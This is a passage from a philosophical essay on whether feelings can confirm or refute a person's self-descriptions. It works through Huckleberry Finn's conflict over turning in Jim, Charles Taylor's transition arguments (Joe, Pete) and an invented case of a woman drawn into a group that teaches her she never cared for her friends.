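So Taylor's reply shows that values are not the product of a bare choice at the time of the dilemma, but not that every description of them is true or false. The student's attachment to his mother could exist before he chooses and still be too unformed for "devotion", "pity" or "guilt at being the son who survived" to be the one right description. Whether he loves her more than he wants revenge may have no answer either. Middelkoop starts from Taylor's rejection of radical choice and defends a multiplicity of valid perspectives, with no universally correct yardstick for choosing among them. To see whether a feeling can count against a description, we need a case in which someone already has a definite opinion of himself and his feelings conflict with it.

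### Huck and the slave hunters

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck, a white boy of thirteen or fourteen from the slave state of Missouri, runs away from his violent father. He drifts down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from his owner, Miss Watson. As they approach free territory, Huck comes to think that he is helping to rob a woman who never did him any harm. He resolves to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once he feels "light as a feather". Jim, who doesn't know Huck's plan, calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has now and the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. Huck feels sick but keeps paddling. Then two men hunting for runaway slaves ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says "He's white". He tells himself that he "hadn't the spunk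 of a rabbit", that he has done wrong, and that a boy with his upbringing will never learn to do right.

Huck's feeling can't be a product of the deed, because he had set out to turn Jim in and the feeling stopped him. Earlier deeds no doubt helped to form it, since he had promised weeks before not to tell on Jim and had kept his promise, but the feeling was already there when he met the hunters.

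Philosophers disagree about what kind of feeling it was. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, takes the episode to be a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. By sympathy he means any fellow-feeling, which he insists is different from a moral judgement. It may lead someone to help a person in distress, or even to think he ought to, but in itself it is only a feeling for that person. Bennett points out that all the reasons in the passage are on the side of Huck's conscience. Huck considers what Miss Watson has done to deserve such treatment, and whether he can escape blame by pleading that he didn't start Jim running. When Jim calls out to him, Huck doesn't consider the claims of friendship, but only reports that Jim's words "take the tuck all out of me".

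In her paper *Moral Worth*, which also became a chapter of her book *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Arpaly argues that Huck responds to a moral reason without knowing it. On the raft, he keeps noticing things that show Jim to be a person like himself. Jim shares his language, his superstitions and his ignorance. Huck never reflects on this, but he increasingly treats Jim as a friend, and at one point is surprised to find himself apologising to him. He can't bring himself to give Jim up, largely because he has come to see him as a person. Arpaly contrasts him with Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The grocer does the right thing by accident, since his reason has nothing to do with what makes it right. Her general claim, as *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* (2007) states it, is that people deserve praise for responding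 to the features that make an action right, whatever they believe about those features.

Much of the debate about Huck is over whether he deserves praise. James Montmarquet denies that he does, because Huck lacks the belief that he ought to help Jim, and *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Huck against him. Whether Huck's sympathy can correct his self-description depends on what kind of feeling it is. If it is a mere urge, it can stop him from acting on his opinion of himself, but it can't show that the opinion is false. If it is a response to something about Jim, it has a content that a description of Huck can leave out or get wrong.

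The details of the scene favour Arpaly, at least on this point. Her description of Bennett's Huck as unable to bear seeing a man in chains makes him sound more squeamish than he is, since Bennett speaks of Huck's natural feeling for his friend. But Huck's resolve starts to fail when Jim mentions their friendship, and he feels sick when Jim mentions a promise. Someone who only shrank from the sight of suffering would have had no special reason to falter at those words. Bennett himself observes that promises to slaves probably don't count in the morality Huck has learned. So Huck's feeling was a response to something his principles had no place for. It need not have involved an unconscious belief about personhood. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons*, a study of how people can grasp reasons they can't state, offers a more modest account, in which Huck may simply have experienced certain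 facts about Jim as directing him to help.

### What Huck gets wrong about himself

Huck's low opinion of himself leaves him feeling "bad and low" and leads him to give up on questions of right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, calls this a disturbing decision with serious repercussions for both Huck and Jim. Huck's opinion of himself also affects how he cares about Jim. Because he regards his feeling for Jim as a weakness, he draws no conclusions from it and never asks, for instance, whether Jim's wife and children have a claim to be free. Like the cynic in Moran's example, who believes that his gratitude is full of resentment, Huck has a self-interpretation that helps to make his attitude what it is but may still be false.

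When Huck calls himself weak and wicked, he makes several claims, and they are mistaken in different ways. One is that he ought to have given Jim up. This is a mistake about slavery, and he would learn nothing new about his motives by correcting it.

Another interpretation is that he failed because he lacked the nerve. That is a claim about himself, and he refutes it within minutes by making up a story in front of two armed men. The hunters want to look at the raft, and Huck puts them off by pretending that the man on it is his father and has smallpox.

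Huck also implies that he has nothing of value to set against his duty to Miss Watson. To judge whether he is right, we need to know whether he only wants Jim to be safe or also thinks he would be a worse person if he stopped caring. When he asks himself how he would feel if he had handed Jim over, he answers that he would feel just as bad as he does now. He may mean that Jim's capture would distress him, which is compatible with mere sympathy. But if he means that he would reproach himself, then loyalty to Jim is one of his values, though he has never called it that.

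Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, argues for self-reproach, citing passages Twain added for his 1895–96 reading tour. In one, Huck complains to his conscience that if he had given Jim up, it would have kept him awake for a week mourning about it. Holton infers that Huck must have recognised the promptings of his heart as moral, because otherwise his conscience could not have reproached him for ignoring them. In another, Huck says as he paddles away from the raft that he "couldn't seem to tell" whether he was doing right or wrong. On this reading, Huck by then had no settled judgement to act against.

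Twain wrote these lines for an audience some ten years after the 1884 novel, so they are better evidence of how he had come to see Huck than of what Huck thinks in it. In the novel, Huck says he knew very well that he had done wrong. But he is no good at doing whatever comes handiest. When he later learns that Jim is a prisoner, he writes to tell Miss Watson where Jim is, agonises over the letter and then tears it up, declaring that he is willing to go to hell. His agonising shows that he has not finished with right and wrong.

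### Feelings that are about something

Taylor gives a general account of such cases in *Self-interpreting animals*. To have an emotion, he argues, is to experience one's situation as mattering in a particular way, and he calls this way of mattering an import. A frightened person, for example, experiences something as dangerous. The import is both what the feeling is about and the person's grounds for having it. Some imports concern the kind of person one is or wants to be, and Taylor thinks we have access to these mainly through our feelings. Someone who never felt shame could learn to apply the word by watching others, but would poorly understand what is shameful and why it matters.

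If feelings are like this, a description of a feeling implies that certain things would strengthen it and others would make it go away. The feeling resists the description if it goes on responding to something else after the person has accepted the description. If Huck had decided that he was only afraid of getting into trouble, his reluctance should have vanished when two slave hunters gave him an easy and respectable opportunity to inform. If he had decided that he was only squeamish, he should have been content to let them fetch Jim while he looked the other way. In fact, his reluctance was strongest when they asked him.

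Taylor's view that finding better words for a feeling also changes it has a precedent in *The Principles of Art* (1938), by the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood. On Collingwood's account, a man who is about to express an emotion is at first aware only of a disturbance in himself that he can't identify. He finds out what it is by expressing it, and when he succeeds he feels easier, though the emotion remains. Collingwood distinguishes this from describing the emotion. If the man says "I'm angry", he puts his feeling in a class with many others, whereas expressing it means getting clear about this particular anger, which may be unlike any he has felt before. So he can't choose his words by comparing them with the emotion, because he doesn't understand it until he has found them.

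Collingwood nevertheless thinks that the process can fail. A person may begin to notice a feeling, take fright at what it is turning out to be, and direct his attention to something less alarming. Collingwood calls this a corruption of consciousness. The person disowns the feeling and may attribute it to somebody else. The woman in the first example might have begun to notice that she was angry with her father for never mentioning his brother, then hurried on to the pleasanter thought that she wanted to know him while there was still time. In that case, her sentence might have been true, but it would still have given a false picture of her because it left out the anger she had turned away from.

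Eugene Gendlin, an American philosopher and psychotherapist, developed a method for checking words against feelings. In *Focusing* (1978) he asks the reader to attend to a "felt sense", a vague bodily awareness of a whole situation, and wait for a word or image that might fit it. The reader then goes back and forth between the word and the felt sense. Nothing changes until the word is right, when she feels a distinct release and the felt sense itself may shift. In one of his examples, a traveller on a plane has a nagging feeling that she has forgotten something. She remembers that she never told a friend she would miss the friend's party, which is true, but the feeling doesn't go away. Then she thinks of some photographs she meant to bring, and the tension is gone.

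The traveller really had forgotten to tell her friend, but her nagging feeling persisted because that wasn't what it was about. Self-descriptions need to face this kind of test, since most of the flattering things people say about their motives mention something that is true of them to some degree. But although she can look in her bag to confirm that the photographs aren't there, her relief is her only evidence that they were what had been bothering her.

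Huck's story is a warning against relying on relief. When he decided to betray his friend, he felt light as a feather and thought all his troubles were gone. Gendlin could reply that Huck was only relieved to have escaped a conflict, and that if he had attended to himself for longer, he would have found the sickness he felt a few minutes later. That seems right, but a person then has to judge which kind of relief she is feeling, and she can misjudge that too.

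### When belief has trained the feeling

A more serious problem is that people's feelings may come from the description they are supposed to test. Clarke finds this throughout the novel. When Jim says that he will have his children stolen if their owner won't sell them, Huck feels sorry for the owner, "a man that hadn't ever done me no harm", but not for the children. Near the end, he helps his friend Tom Sawyer keep Jim locked in a cabin for three weeks so that they can stage an elaborate escape. They fill the cabin with rats and snakes and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food. When the brass damages Jim's teeth, Huck is pleased with how well it worked. Clarke concludes that Huck's sympathies aren't a reliable check on his principles, because the principles have shaped them.

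Holton sets these chapters aside on the ground that Twain seems to have stopped portraying Huck's psychology carefully by then. But the sympathy for the slave owner appears in the same chapter as the lie to the hunters, so Clarke's point doesn't depend on the ending. Bennett gives an even starker example, the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who believed that the saved will feel no pity when they see the torments of the damned, because they will know that God has none. Someone who managed to adjust his pity to his doctrine this completely would never feel any resistance to the doctrine.

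Training is seldom so complete. Twain recalled that when he was ten, he saw a man kill a slave by throwing a lump of iron ore at him for doing something awkwardly. He had grown up believing that slavery was right, and he knew that the man was entitled to kill his slave. Yet the killing seemed to him "somehow wrong", though he couldn't have explained why. Huck's feeling for Jim likewise came from their life together, not from what people in Missouri had taught him. A feeling can test a description to the extent that the feeling comes from something other than training.

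This makes feelings that conflict with a self-description better evidence than feelings that agree with it. Suppose a woman has long believed that she is devoted to her work and, with invented numbers, that her feelings would agree with this belief 95% of the time if it were true. Because holding the belief for so long has trained her feelings, they would also agree with it 80% of the time if it were false. If we start with even odds, agreement raises the probability that she is devoted only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. But if she dreads every Monday despite this training, the probability falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

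### Phobias, false guilt and rival feelings

However, some feelings persist whatever the person believes. If the woman is prone to dread and would dislike Mondays 15% of the time even if she were devoted to her work, her dread lowers the probability only to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.20), or about 43%. Phobias are the extreme case, since someone can know that house spiders are harmless and still be terrified of them.

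But her terror conflicts with a belief about spiders. If she also said that spiders don't bother her, she would be describing herself, and her terror would refute that description. A feeling can therefore be mistaken about the world and still be good evidence about the person who has it.

This defence works less well for values than for fears. Suppose a man has left a strict church and still feels guilty whenever he works on a Sunday. His guilt shows that he isn't indifferent to the old rule, but not that he still thinks it worth keeping. He may sincerely regard the guilt as a leftover from his childhood. It would feel the same whether or not he still held the value, so he can't tell from the guilt alone which is true. Huck has this trouble too. Later in the novel he feels "to blame, somehow" for something he knows he didn't do, and he decides that a person's conscience has no sense.

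Huck's guilt about Miss Watson conflicts with any favourable description of him as persistently as his feeling for Jim conflicts with an unfavourable one. If such a conflict were enough to refute a description, he could accept neither. Bennett thinks that people should test their principles against their sympathies, but he refuses to give the sympathies "a blank cheque in advance", since someone fighting in a just war may have to act in spite of them. Holton compares sympathy to seeing. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal even after we have measured them. Sympathy pushes us towards a moral belief in much the same way, and we may sometimes have to discount it, although the conflict remains. The comparison is apt, but we can check the lines by measuring them, and Huck has no similar way to find out which of his two feelings is misleading.

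### Can people tell whether the words fit?

In the cases so far, the person could tell what she felt. Eric Schwitzgebel doubts even this ability in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008). When his wife tells him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes, he introspects as honestly as he can and finds no anger. He says he is wrong, as he usually is on these occasions, because she reads his face better than he can introspect. If this is common, then noticing no conflict between one's feelings and one's words is weak evidence that the words fit. Experiments in which people accept an altered record of their own opinions support the same conclusion.

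Peter Carruthers goes further in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He argues that people have no direct access to their own judgements, intentions and decisions. They infer them from what they do, what they say to themselves and what they sense in their bodies, using the same abilities with which they understand others. On this view, the woman may be directly aware of a tightness in her chest and of its unpleasantness, but she has to infer that it is about her father. This is awkward for Taylor and Gendlin, because a self-description is supposed to match the import of a feeling, and she would not be able to simply observe that import.

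Bennett's treatment of the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler shows how easily such an inference can go wrong. Bennett believed that Himmler kept his human sympathies while he organised mass murder, and that his nausea and stomach convulsions were signs of the conflict. Holton objects that Himmler was discussing his stomach pains with his fiancée in 1928, long before he had anyone killed, and that he put them down to his constant efforts to be good and disciplined. Holton finds no evidence that Himmler ever felt sympathy for his victims, and if he is right, Bennett mistook a stomach complaint for a sign of moral feeling.

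These doubts are a strong objection to any method that relies on a private sense of fit, but a weaker objection to the idea that feelings can resist a self-description. Schwitzgebel's anger did resist his denial, and his wife could see it. Huck barely examined his feelings. His feeling for Jim showed in his inability to get the words out and in the skill of the lie he told instead. If Carruthers is right, a person's knowledge of her own feelings is closer to a perceptive friend's knowledge of them than philosophers used to think, and both can learn from what she repeatedly finds herself unable to do.

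### Two ways for Huck to go on

Huck couldn't turn Jim in that day, and this rules out some descriptions of him. He was not indifferent to what happened to Jim, and he did not keep silent out of fear. But several other descriptions remain possible. Arpaly thinks he had recognised Jim as a person. Clarke thinks he had only come to feel that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than other slaves, and points out that both hypotheses explain the lie to the hunters equally well.

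A later episode in the novel gives Clarke some support. When Jim gives up his best chance of freedom so that a doctor can treat Tom, who has a bullet in his leg, Huck explains it by saying that Jim is "white inside". By making Jim an exception, Huck can admire him and still think that slavery is right. But this happens long after Huck meets the hunters, and his feeling may have become more definite in the meantime. When he meets them, it may not yet be a feeling about either all human beings or one exceptional man.

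Bennett notes that it never occurs to Huck that nobody can own a person, and so he can't be stealing Jim. If somebody had suggested this to him on the raft, he might have accepted it, and his feeling for Jim might have grown to include Jim's wife and children. Huck's thought that Jim was white inside narrowed the feeling instead. Either thought would have made sense of his reluctance to betray Jim, and nothing in the reluctance itself favoured one over the other.

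## Joe and Pete: judging a self-description by the step that led to it

Huck's feeling for Jim fitted two descriptions equally well. In a case like this, it may help to ask how the person came to each description. If someone gives up an opinion of himself because he has found a mistake in it, he seems better off than before, even if nobody can compare either opinion directly with what he feels. Taylor defends this idea in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989). He calls the move from one view to another a transition, and argues that people can sometimes show that a transition is a gain without an external standard for judging each view separately.

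His character Joe doesn't know whether he loves Anne. He resents her, and has confusedly assumed that people can't love someone they resent. Then he sees that love and resentment are distinct feelings that can exist together. Once he stops letting the resentment distract him from the strength of his love, he becomes certain that he loves her.

Pete screams at his parents, is arrogant with his younger siblings, and feels resentful and unhappy all the time. His parents tell a social worker that he seems to feel cheated of his rights. Later Pete comes to describe his former feelings the same way. He had felt that the family owed him more because he was the eldest, though he would never have agreed to such a principle if someone had stated it. When he recognises the principle, he rejects it, and he now thinks people shouldn't treat their families as he treated his.

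Joe and Pete are both confident that they understand themselves better than before. Taylor thinks they are entitled to this confidence, because each reached his new view by clearing up a confusion. Such a transition is an epistemic gain even if the new view is not final. Taylor builds up to this claim with two less radical kinds of argument, which he illustrates with examples from the history of science.

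### Explaining a rival's failures

Taylor observes that in discussions of moral disagreement, somebody soon asks for criteria, meaning considerations that both sides have to accept and that are enough to prove one side right. Sceptics then point out that in any deep dispute, each side rejects whatever would prove the other right. Taylor replies that a comparison doesn't always need criteria.

He takes this idea from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's 1977 essay *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative and the philosophy of science* (collected in MacIntyre 2006). The essay opens with people who suddenly can't make sense of those around them. One man believes that his employers and colleagues value him highly until he loses his job. Another falls out of love and can't understand how he could have been so mistaken about the woman. They discover that evidence that seemed to point one way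 had allowed rival interpretations all along. According to MacIntyre, such a crisis ends when the person finds a new narrative that explains both how he could intelligibly have held his old beliefs and how they could have misled him so badly. MacIntyre holds that a scientific theory replaces its predecessor in a similar way.

Taylor points out that someone who adopts a new theory may come to understand why the old one kept running into trouble. People often overlook this when they compare rival theories by how many facts each explains. Aristotelian physicists believed that nothing moves unless something is moving it, so they had to say what pushes a cannonball once it has left the cannon, and they never found anything that could. Physicists who accept inertia don't think that continued motion in a straight line needs explaining. They can explain both the cannonball's motion and why the Aristotelians'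 search failed. An Aristotelian had nothing comparable to say about Galileo, so only the move from Aristotle to Galileo, not the reverse, makes sense as a gain in understanding.

Self-descriptions can differ in the same way. Suppose a man considers himself easy-going but quarrels with colleagues in every job he takes. He blames one quarrel on tiredness and another on a difficult manager. If he comes to believe that he can't bear being overlooked, he can explain both the quarrels and why he kept needing excuses for them. If he had instead gone from thinking himself touchy to thinking himself easy-going, the change would not have explained anything that had puzzled him.

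### A success that the rival can't dismiss

The Aristotelians knew that projectiles were a problem for them, but Taylor's next kind of argument works even against people whose view has no difficulties by their own standards. Before the seventeenth century, he argues, understanding nature meant grasping the meaningful order to which things belong and finding one's own place in it, and the ability to control things counted for little. If we point to modern technology as proof that Galileo's successors were right, we seem to be judging the older scientists by a standard they didn't accept. Taylor agrees that debate could not have settled the matter before either side had any results.

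But the older scientists did recognise that someone who can find his way about and get things done in a domain understands it in some sense. They assumed that this practical knowledge would always remain minor and disorganised. They could not explain its enormous growth, and eventually they could not treat it as irrelevant. The modern scientists had no corresponding problem. Taylor sees a partly similar change in attitudes to punishment. People who watched public torture in the eighteenth century thought that pain mattered, but also that a terrible crime had upset an order which only a terrible punishment could restore. As belief in that order declined, the suffering came to matter much more.

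This kind of argument can also apply to a single life. A woman believes that she cares only about solitary work, and she has never had reason to doubt it. Then a colleague falls ill, she has to run a team for a year, and she finds that she looks forward to it every morning. She can't explain this enjoyment with her old self-description. She can't dismiss it either, because she has always accepted that what people enjoy is some evidence of what they care about.

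### A second look at an elephant

In both kinds of argument, the losing side has to acknowledge something that counts against it. Taylor thinks cases like Joe's don't require even this. We can see directly that the transition is a gain, because it consists in removing a contradiction, clearing up a confusion or taking account of something relevant that the person had ignored.

His simplest example is a teacher who walks into a classroom and seems to see a pink elephant with yellow polka dots. He shakes his head, rubs his eyes, looks again carefully and sees that there really is one. At first he would have said only that there might be an elephant, which is a safer claim than that there definitely is one. Yet he trusts his second perception more, because he knows he has improved the conditions for seeing. Usually we conclude that a change of view was an improvement because the new view does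 better than the old one. Here the order is reversed, and the teacher trusts his new view because he knows that the step that led to it was an improvement.

This knowledge depends on how reliable the teacher's second look is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one classroom in a million contains a painted elephant, and that when there isn't one, a tired teacher's first glance gives him the impression of one once in 10,000 times. If he would always notice a real elephant, the odds after his first glance are still about 100 to 1 against it. If a careful second look repeats the mistake only once in 100,000 times, the odds become about 1,000 to 1 in favour. But if somebody has drugged his coffee so that a second look repeats the mistake half the time, and the other figures stay the same, the odds are still 50 to 1 against an elephant, even though he rubs his eyes just as carefully and feels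 just as sure.

The teacher's confidence depends on how reliable careful looking is, which he has learned from the many times he could check what he saw by walking up and touching it. Joe has probably clarified his feelings for someone only a few times, and he had much less to check the results against.

Taylor admits that such cases concern a single person and often involve a confidence that the person can't put into words, so one could doubt whether they have anything to do with argument. He replies that a friend could use the same reasoning to help Joe, by suggesting that Joe is confused about love and resentment. If Joe accepts the suggestion, he makes the transition. Taylor believes that this is the most common form of practical reasoning in our lives. However, it raises the problem of how much someone's acceptance shows when an expert has pressed an interpretation on him.

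### Less false than before

A transition argument supports only the claim that the new view is better than the one it replaced, or "less false", as Taylor puts it. By contrast, a physicist who proves that gravitational attraction varies with the inverse square of the distance has also ruled out every other power. Joe may decide in ten years that what he called love was mostly a fear of being alone. His earlier step could still have been a gain, since he would have understood himself even less if he had gone on treating his resentment as proof that he didn't love her.

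Taylor quotes MacIntyre's remark that the most we can claim is to have the best account anyone has given so far, and that our beliefs about what makes an account the best will also change. (Taylor later turned the idea of a best account into a standard of its own.)

A gain in understanding also need not make anyone happier. Taylor says that people who learn that their way of life is only one of many may become less happy and lose something valuable, but they have a truer understanding of the human condition. By the same reasoning, that things are much better at Pete's home doesn't show that he is right about himself.

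If we can rank self-interpretations by the transitions that led to them, we have a possible solution to the puzzle about truth. One of the three conflicting claims was that a self-interpretation is accurate only if it matches a fact independent of it. We could reject this claim and still call some accepted self-interpretations more accurate than others, because we would be comparing each one with the view it replaced. Whether this works for Joe depends on whether he loved Anne before he was sure of it.

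### Did Joe find his love or settle it?

Taylor doesn't describe the months of doubt, so we can fill them in differently. Suppose Joe worried whenever Anne drove in the snow, and turned down a post abroad without quite knowing why. Then he loved her all along, and a false belief about love kept him from seeing it. Taylor's wording favours this reading, since he speaks of Joe's "recognizing the strength" of his love. On this reading, Joe's new description is accurate because it matches a love that was there before he described it. He discovered this love through the transition, and the case gives us no reason to think that a self-description can be accurate without an independent fact to match.

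Suppose instead that Joe was drawn to Anne on some days and avoided her on others. Whenever he felt a flash of resentment, he took it as a sign that he didn't love her and put off making plans with her. When he gives up his assumption about resentment, he stops holding back, and over the following weeks his affection grows into love. On this reading, he did not love her before, or at least there was no definite answer as to whether he did.

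His step was still an improvement, because he no longer relies on a false belief about love. But he could have cleared up the same confusion and reached the opposite conclusion. He might have said, "Resentment doesn't settle it, but I notice that I don't much want to be with her." If he had acted on this, his affection would probably have faded and he would have been right. Both conclusions are free of the old confusion, so the transition argument gives no reason to prefer either, which leaves Joe in much the same position as Huck.

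On the second reading, it is also unclear what was less false than what. Joe was right to say he wasn't sure whether he loved Anne while his feelings were unsettled, and right to say he loved her once he had settled them. The belief he corrected was about love in general. If this reading is correct, his self-description changed because he had changed, and the earlier one need not have been a mistake.

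People in Joe's position can find it hard to tell which reading is true of them. Van Fraassen (2008), in *Sloughs of despond, mountains of joy*, takes up the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's discussion of a scene in Proust. Marcel examines his feelings like a scientist and concludes that he no longer loves Albertine. Then he hears that she has gone, and the shock overturns his conviction. The shock may have revealed a love that was there all along, or losing her may have revived a love that had died. Marcel might feel the same shock in either case. Joe's best evidence comes from before he changed his mind, since the new description can't have caused what he did then. But he has to be careful with that evidence, because he now remembers those months as a man in love would.

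### More than one way to remove a contradiction

An obvious objection is that Taylor assumes what he needs to prove. If Joe doesn't love Anne, he has acquired a confusion instead of clearing one up. We seem to need to know that his new description is accurate before we can call his step a clarification, in which case we can't use the step to show that the description is accurate.

The objection is too quick, because Joe's assumption was a general one and he can test it on other people. Most parents have resented a baby who kept them awake for weeks, and they loved it at the time. From such cases Joe can learn that his assumption was false before he knows what he feels for Anne. But this doesn't get him all the way to his conclusion. He was struggling with three thoughts that can't all be true:

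- I resent Anne.
- Nobody loves a person he resents.
- I love Anne.

Joe could remove the contradiction by rejecting any one of the conflicting thoughts. If he persuaded himself that he had never resented her, for example, his thoughts would be consistent, but he would understand himself less well than before. Removing a contradiction reduces error only if the person gives up something false.

Joe gives up the general assumption, and other people's experience shows that he is right to do so. His resentment is then no longer a reason to think that he doesn't love Anne. But it isn't a reason to think that he does, because a man who felt only resentment towards her could learn the same lesson. Joe's new certainty that he loves her has to rest on his other feelings and on how he treats her.

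Pete also has more than one way to become consistent. His unspoken belief that the eldest child deserves more conflicted with what he openly thought about how to treat people. A farmer's son who grew up expecting to inherit the land might bring the same belief into the open and decide he agrees with it. Taylor answers that Pete would never have subscribed to the principle and couldn't have kept believing it once he recognised what it was. So which way Pete changes depends on his other values. This seems acceptable if we want to know what Pete values, because a belief he rejects as soon as he sees it clearly has a weaker claim to be one of his values than one he continues to stand by.

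Pete could still be wrong about the past. His parents suggested that he felt cheated of his rights, and they had an interest in a quieter home. If they had made him look after the younger children every afternoon and never thanked him, he might have resented the unfair burden without ever expecting privileges. One way to find out is to ask whether he would have minded less if his parents had given him a bigger room and left the afternoons as they were. If not, Pete is right that he doesn't believe in special rights for the eldest, but wrong to think that such a belief caused his anger.

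### Converts and second thoughts

Converts often feel that they have finally seen the truth, and so do people who have been manipulated. Van Fraassen discusses Sammy Mountjoy, the narrator of William Golding's novel *Free Fall*, who is a prisoner of the Nazis. Alone in a cell, Mountjoy ends up screaming in terror. When he walks out into the prison yard, the wooden huts seem to shine and he believes that he sees people as they really are. Van Fraassen comments that such an experience does not guarantee truth, and that the person may later disavow it, rightly or wrongly.

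The Stoics thought that if an impression is irresistible, that shows it is true. Their Sceptic opponents replied that false impressions can be just as irresistible. According to van Fraassen's *The Peculiar Effects of Love and Desire* (1985), the Sceptics held that an impression often stops being irresistible once the person thinks of other ways it could be false. Someone who has talked about snakes all evening may see a snake on the veranda when there is only a rope.

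Not all conversions are irrational. *MacIntyre narrative rationality and faith* (2001) points out that on MacIntyre's view, people whose tradition is in crisis may find what they need in another tradition. Their conversion is then a move towards greater intelligibility. So we need a way to tell this kind of conversion from one that only feels like it.

An invented story in van Fraassen's essay shows that the feeling of seeing through an illusion can't be enough to establish that a new self-description is more accurate. A man arranges to meet Mme. X, a former lover he has never forgotten. A week before the meeting he falls violently in love with a woman he has met on the Metro, and nothing comes of the reunion. Looking back, he decides that he was deceiving himself and used the infatuation to avoid a reconciliation he didn't want. Later, he decides that *this* conclusion was the self-deception,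 and that he had wanted Mme. X after all but found it comforting to believe he had lost nothing. Van Fraassen asks why the man should expect not to change his mind again.

The man believed that he wanted the reconciliation, gave up that belief, and later returned to it. Each change felt like the end of an illusion, but they can't both have brought him closer to the truth, because the second restored the belief that the first had replaced.

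Taylor could fairly reply that a transition has to reduce error, not merely feel as if it does. But then somebody has to examine the step, and the person who has just taken it may be in a poor position to do so. Van Fraassen argues that we can accuse someone of self-deception only from a point of view he doesn't share, although he may come to share it later. So nobody can truly and rationally say, "I am now deceiving myself about this, in this particular way."

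### Better by whose standards?

Neil Levy's *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability* (2000) raises a different worry, about disagreements between whole world-views. Levy finds two main arguments in Taylor for thinking that people can overcome such disagreements. The first, which he calls the argument from the human condition, is presumably Taylor's appeal to things that all human beings implicitly recognise, such as the link between understanding and practical ability. Levy thinks that this argument may succeed in Taylor's own example but that we can't generalise it. He considers the second, the transition argument, even weaker, because all the evidence it produces is compatible with thoroughgoing relativism. He adds that even if both arguments worked, they would not show that it is irrational to keep rejecting the practice they vindicate.

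Others read Taylor's arguments as a defence against relativism. Gracia Calandín, in *Charles Taylor*, treats the transition arguments as part of a "hermeneutical realism". Taylor claims less than Levy's criticism might suggest. He says that relativism "still has something going for it", and admits that we have almost no understanding of what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs. He advises seeing in each case how far argument will go.

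Levy's objection, applied to a single life, would be that Pete's new view is better only by Pete's own standards. That would be a serious problem if he had acquired those standards along with the view, since almost any view looks good by standards that come with it. But Pete rejected the principle about eldest children because of values he already had, and the evidence about parents and babies would have convinced Joe even while he was in doubt. In both cases the step is an improvement by standards the person accepted before and after it.

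A relativist can reply that another boy with different starting values might have embraced the principle. This reply has some force if the question is what families owe their eldest children, but very little if the question is what Pete values, since that is supposed to depend on Pete.

Levy's point about irrationality also has a parallel in Joe's case. Joe might see that love and resentment are compatible and still not know whether he loves Anne, without being irrational, because he has only lost one reason for doubt. The objection about standards is much harder to answer when somebody gives the person a new standard and the new self-description together.

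### The woman who never cared for her friends

Suppose Nora has had the same four friends since school. At twenty-six, after a painful break-up, she moves into a house where a group meets every evening to examine its members' attachments. Its leaders teach that friendships with outsiders are arrangements for mutual use. Within six months Nora has stopped answering her friends' messages. "I realise now that I never cared for them," she says. She was often bored at their dinners, she envied one of them for her flat, and she usually rang them when she was lonely. She feels she has finally faced facts that she had been too comfortable to look at.

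Nora's doctrine explains her old view's apparent failures only in general terms. It accounts for the boredom, the envy and her former belief that she cared, since it implies that people flatter themselves about their friendships. This seems to be the kind of narrative that MacIntyre asks for, but she could say the same about any friendship between any two people. The physicists who accepted inertia, by contrast, could explain why the Aristotelians had trouble with projectiles in particular. It is also doubtful whether Nora's old view had failed at all, since her occasional boredom had never puzzled her while she believed that she cared for her friends.

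Nora's friends can tell a plausible story in which the same transition is a loss. She was lonely after the break-up, she heard every evening that outsiders were using her, and she stopped seeing the people who could have told her otherwise. Her friends can also explain why the new belief appeals to her. Van Fraassen discusses George Crabbe's poem "The Parting Hour", in which an old sailor has returned to his first love but dreams of the wife and children he left behind in Spain. He observes that the sailor could make his loss bearable by "realising" that his Spanish happiness had been an illusion. Similarly, if Nora believes she never cared for the four friends she gave up, she can think she lost nothing. Because her friends can tell this story, she can't claim that her change of view makes sense only as a gain.

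The other members of the group can point out that Nora is calmer and happier than she was. Her friends can't dismiss this as irrelevant, but they can easily explain it by the company she now has every evening. The group has more difficulty explaining why, two winters earlier, Nora drove through the night to a friend whose baby had died, stayed for a week and told nobody else about it. The members can say that she wanted to feel needed, and they can probably find a similar motive for everything she ever did for her friends. So the argument from unexplained success counts against them but need not force them to give in.

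Nora's mistake is clearest under Taylor's third kind of argument, which examines the step itself. She has added an assumption rather than taken account of a neglected fact, since she had always known that she was sometimes bored and envious. She now assumes that a person who cares for her friends is never bored by them, never envies them and never turns to them out of need. Without this assumption, the facts she mentions don't support her conclusion. Joe got rid of an assumption of this kind, and Nora could test hers as he could, by looking at other people. The members of the house also bore and envy one another, and they say that they care for each other deeply.

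She may be unwilling to make the test. If the leaders have also taught her that caring inside the group is something quite different, she will reject the comparison, and her transition will still look like a gain by her new standards. Levy's criticism applies best here. Her friends can show that, by the standards she used to share with them, she has no good reason for her new belief, but they may be unable to show her this by her current standards.

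A mistake in the step also doesn't prove that the conclusion is false, since people sometimes reach the truth by bad reasoning. Nora might really have been a cold friend who used the other four. The evidence against this is the night drive and the week she spent with her friend, both of which happened regardless of how her opinions change.

After half a year of believing the friendships were worthless and ignoring every message, Nora may be right to say she doesn't care for her friends now. But, as with false guilt, her later opinion can't change what she felt before. If she leaves the group, she may realize she was wrong about the past and still find that the affection has not come back.

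## The sceptic who still admires courage: what one cannot do without

A transition argument compares a self-description with the one it replaced, so it can't help assess a view somebody has always held, or two views she is considering for the first time. Taylor offers a more general standard, the best account principle, in the early chapters of *Sources of the Self*. It holds, roughly, that we should accept as real whatever we can't avoid mentioning when we make the best sense we can of our lives. He uses it mainly against people who doubt that values are real.

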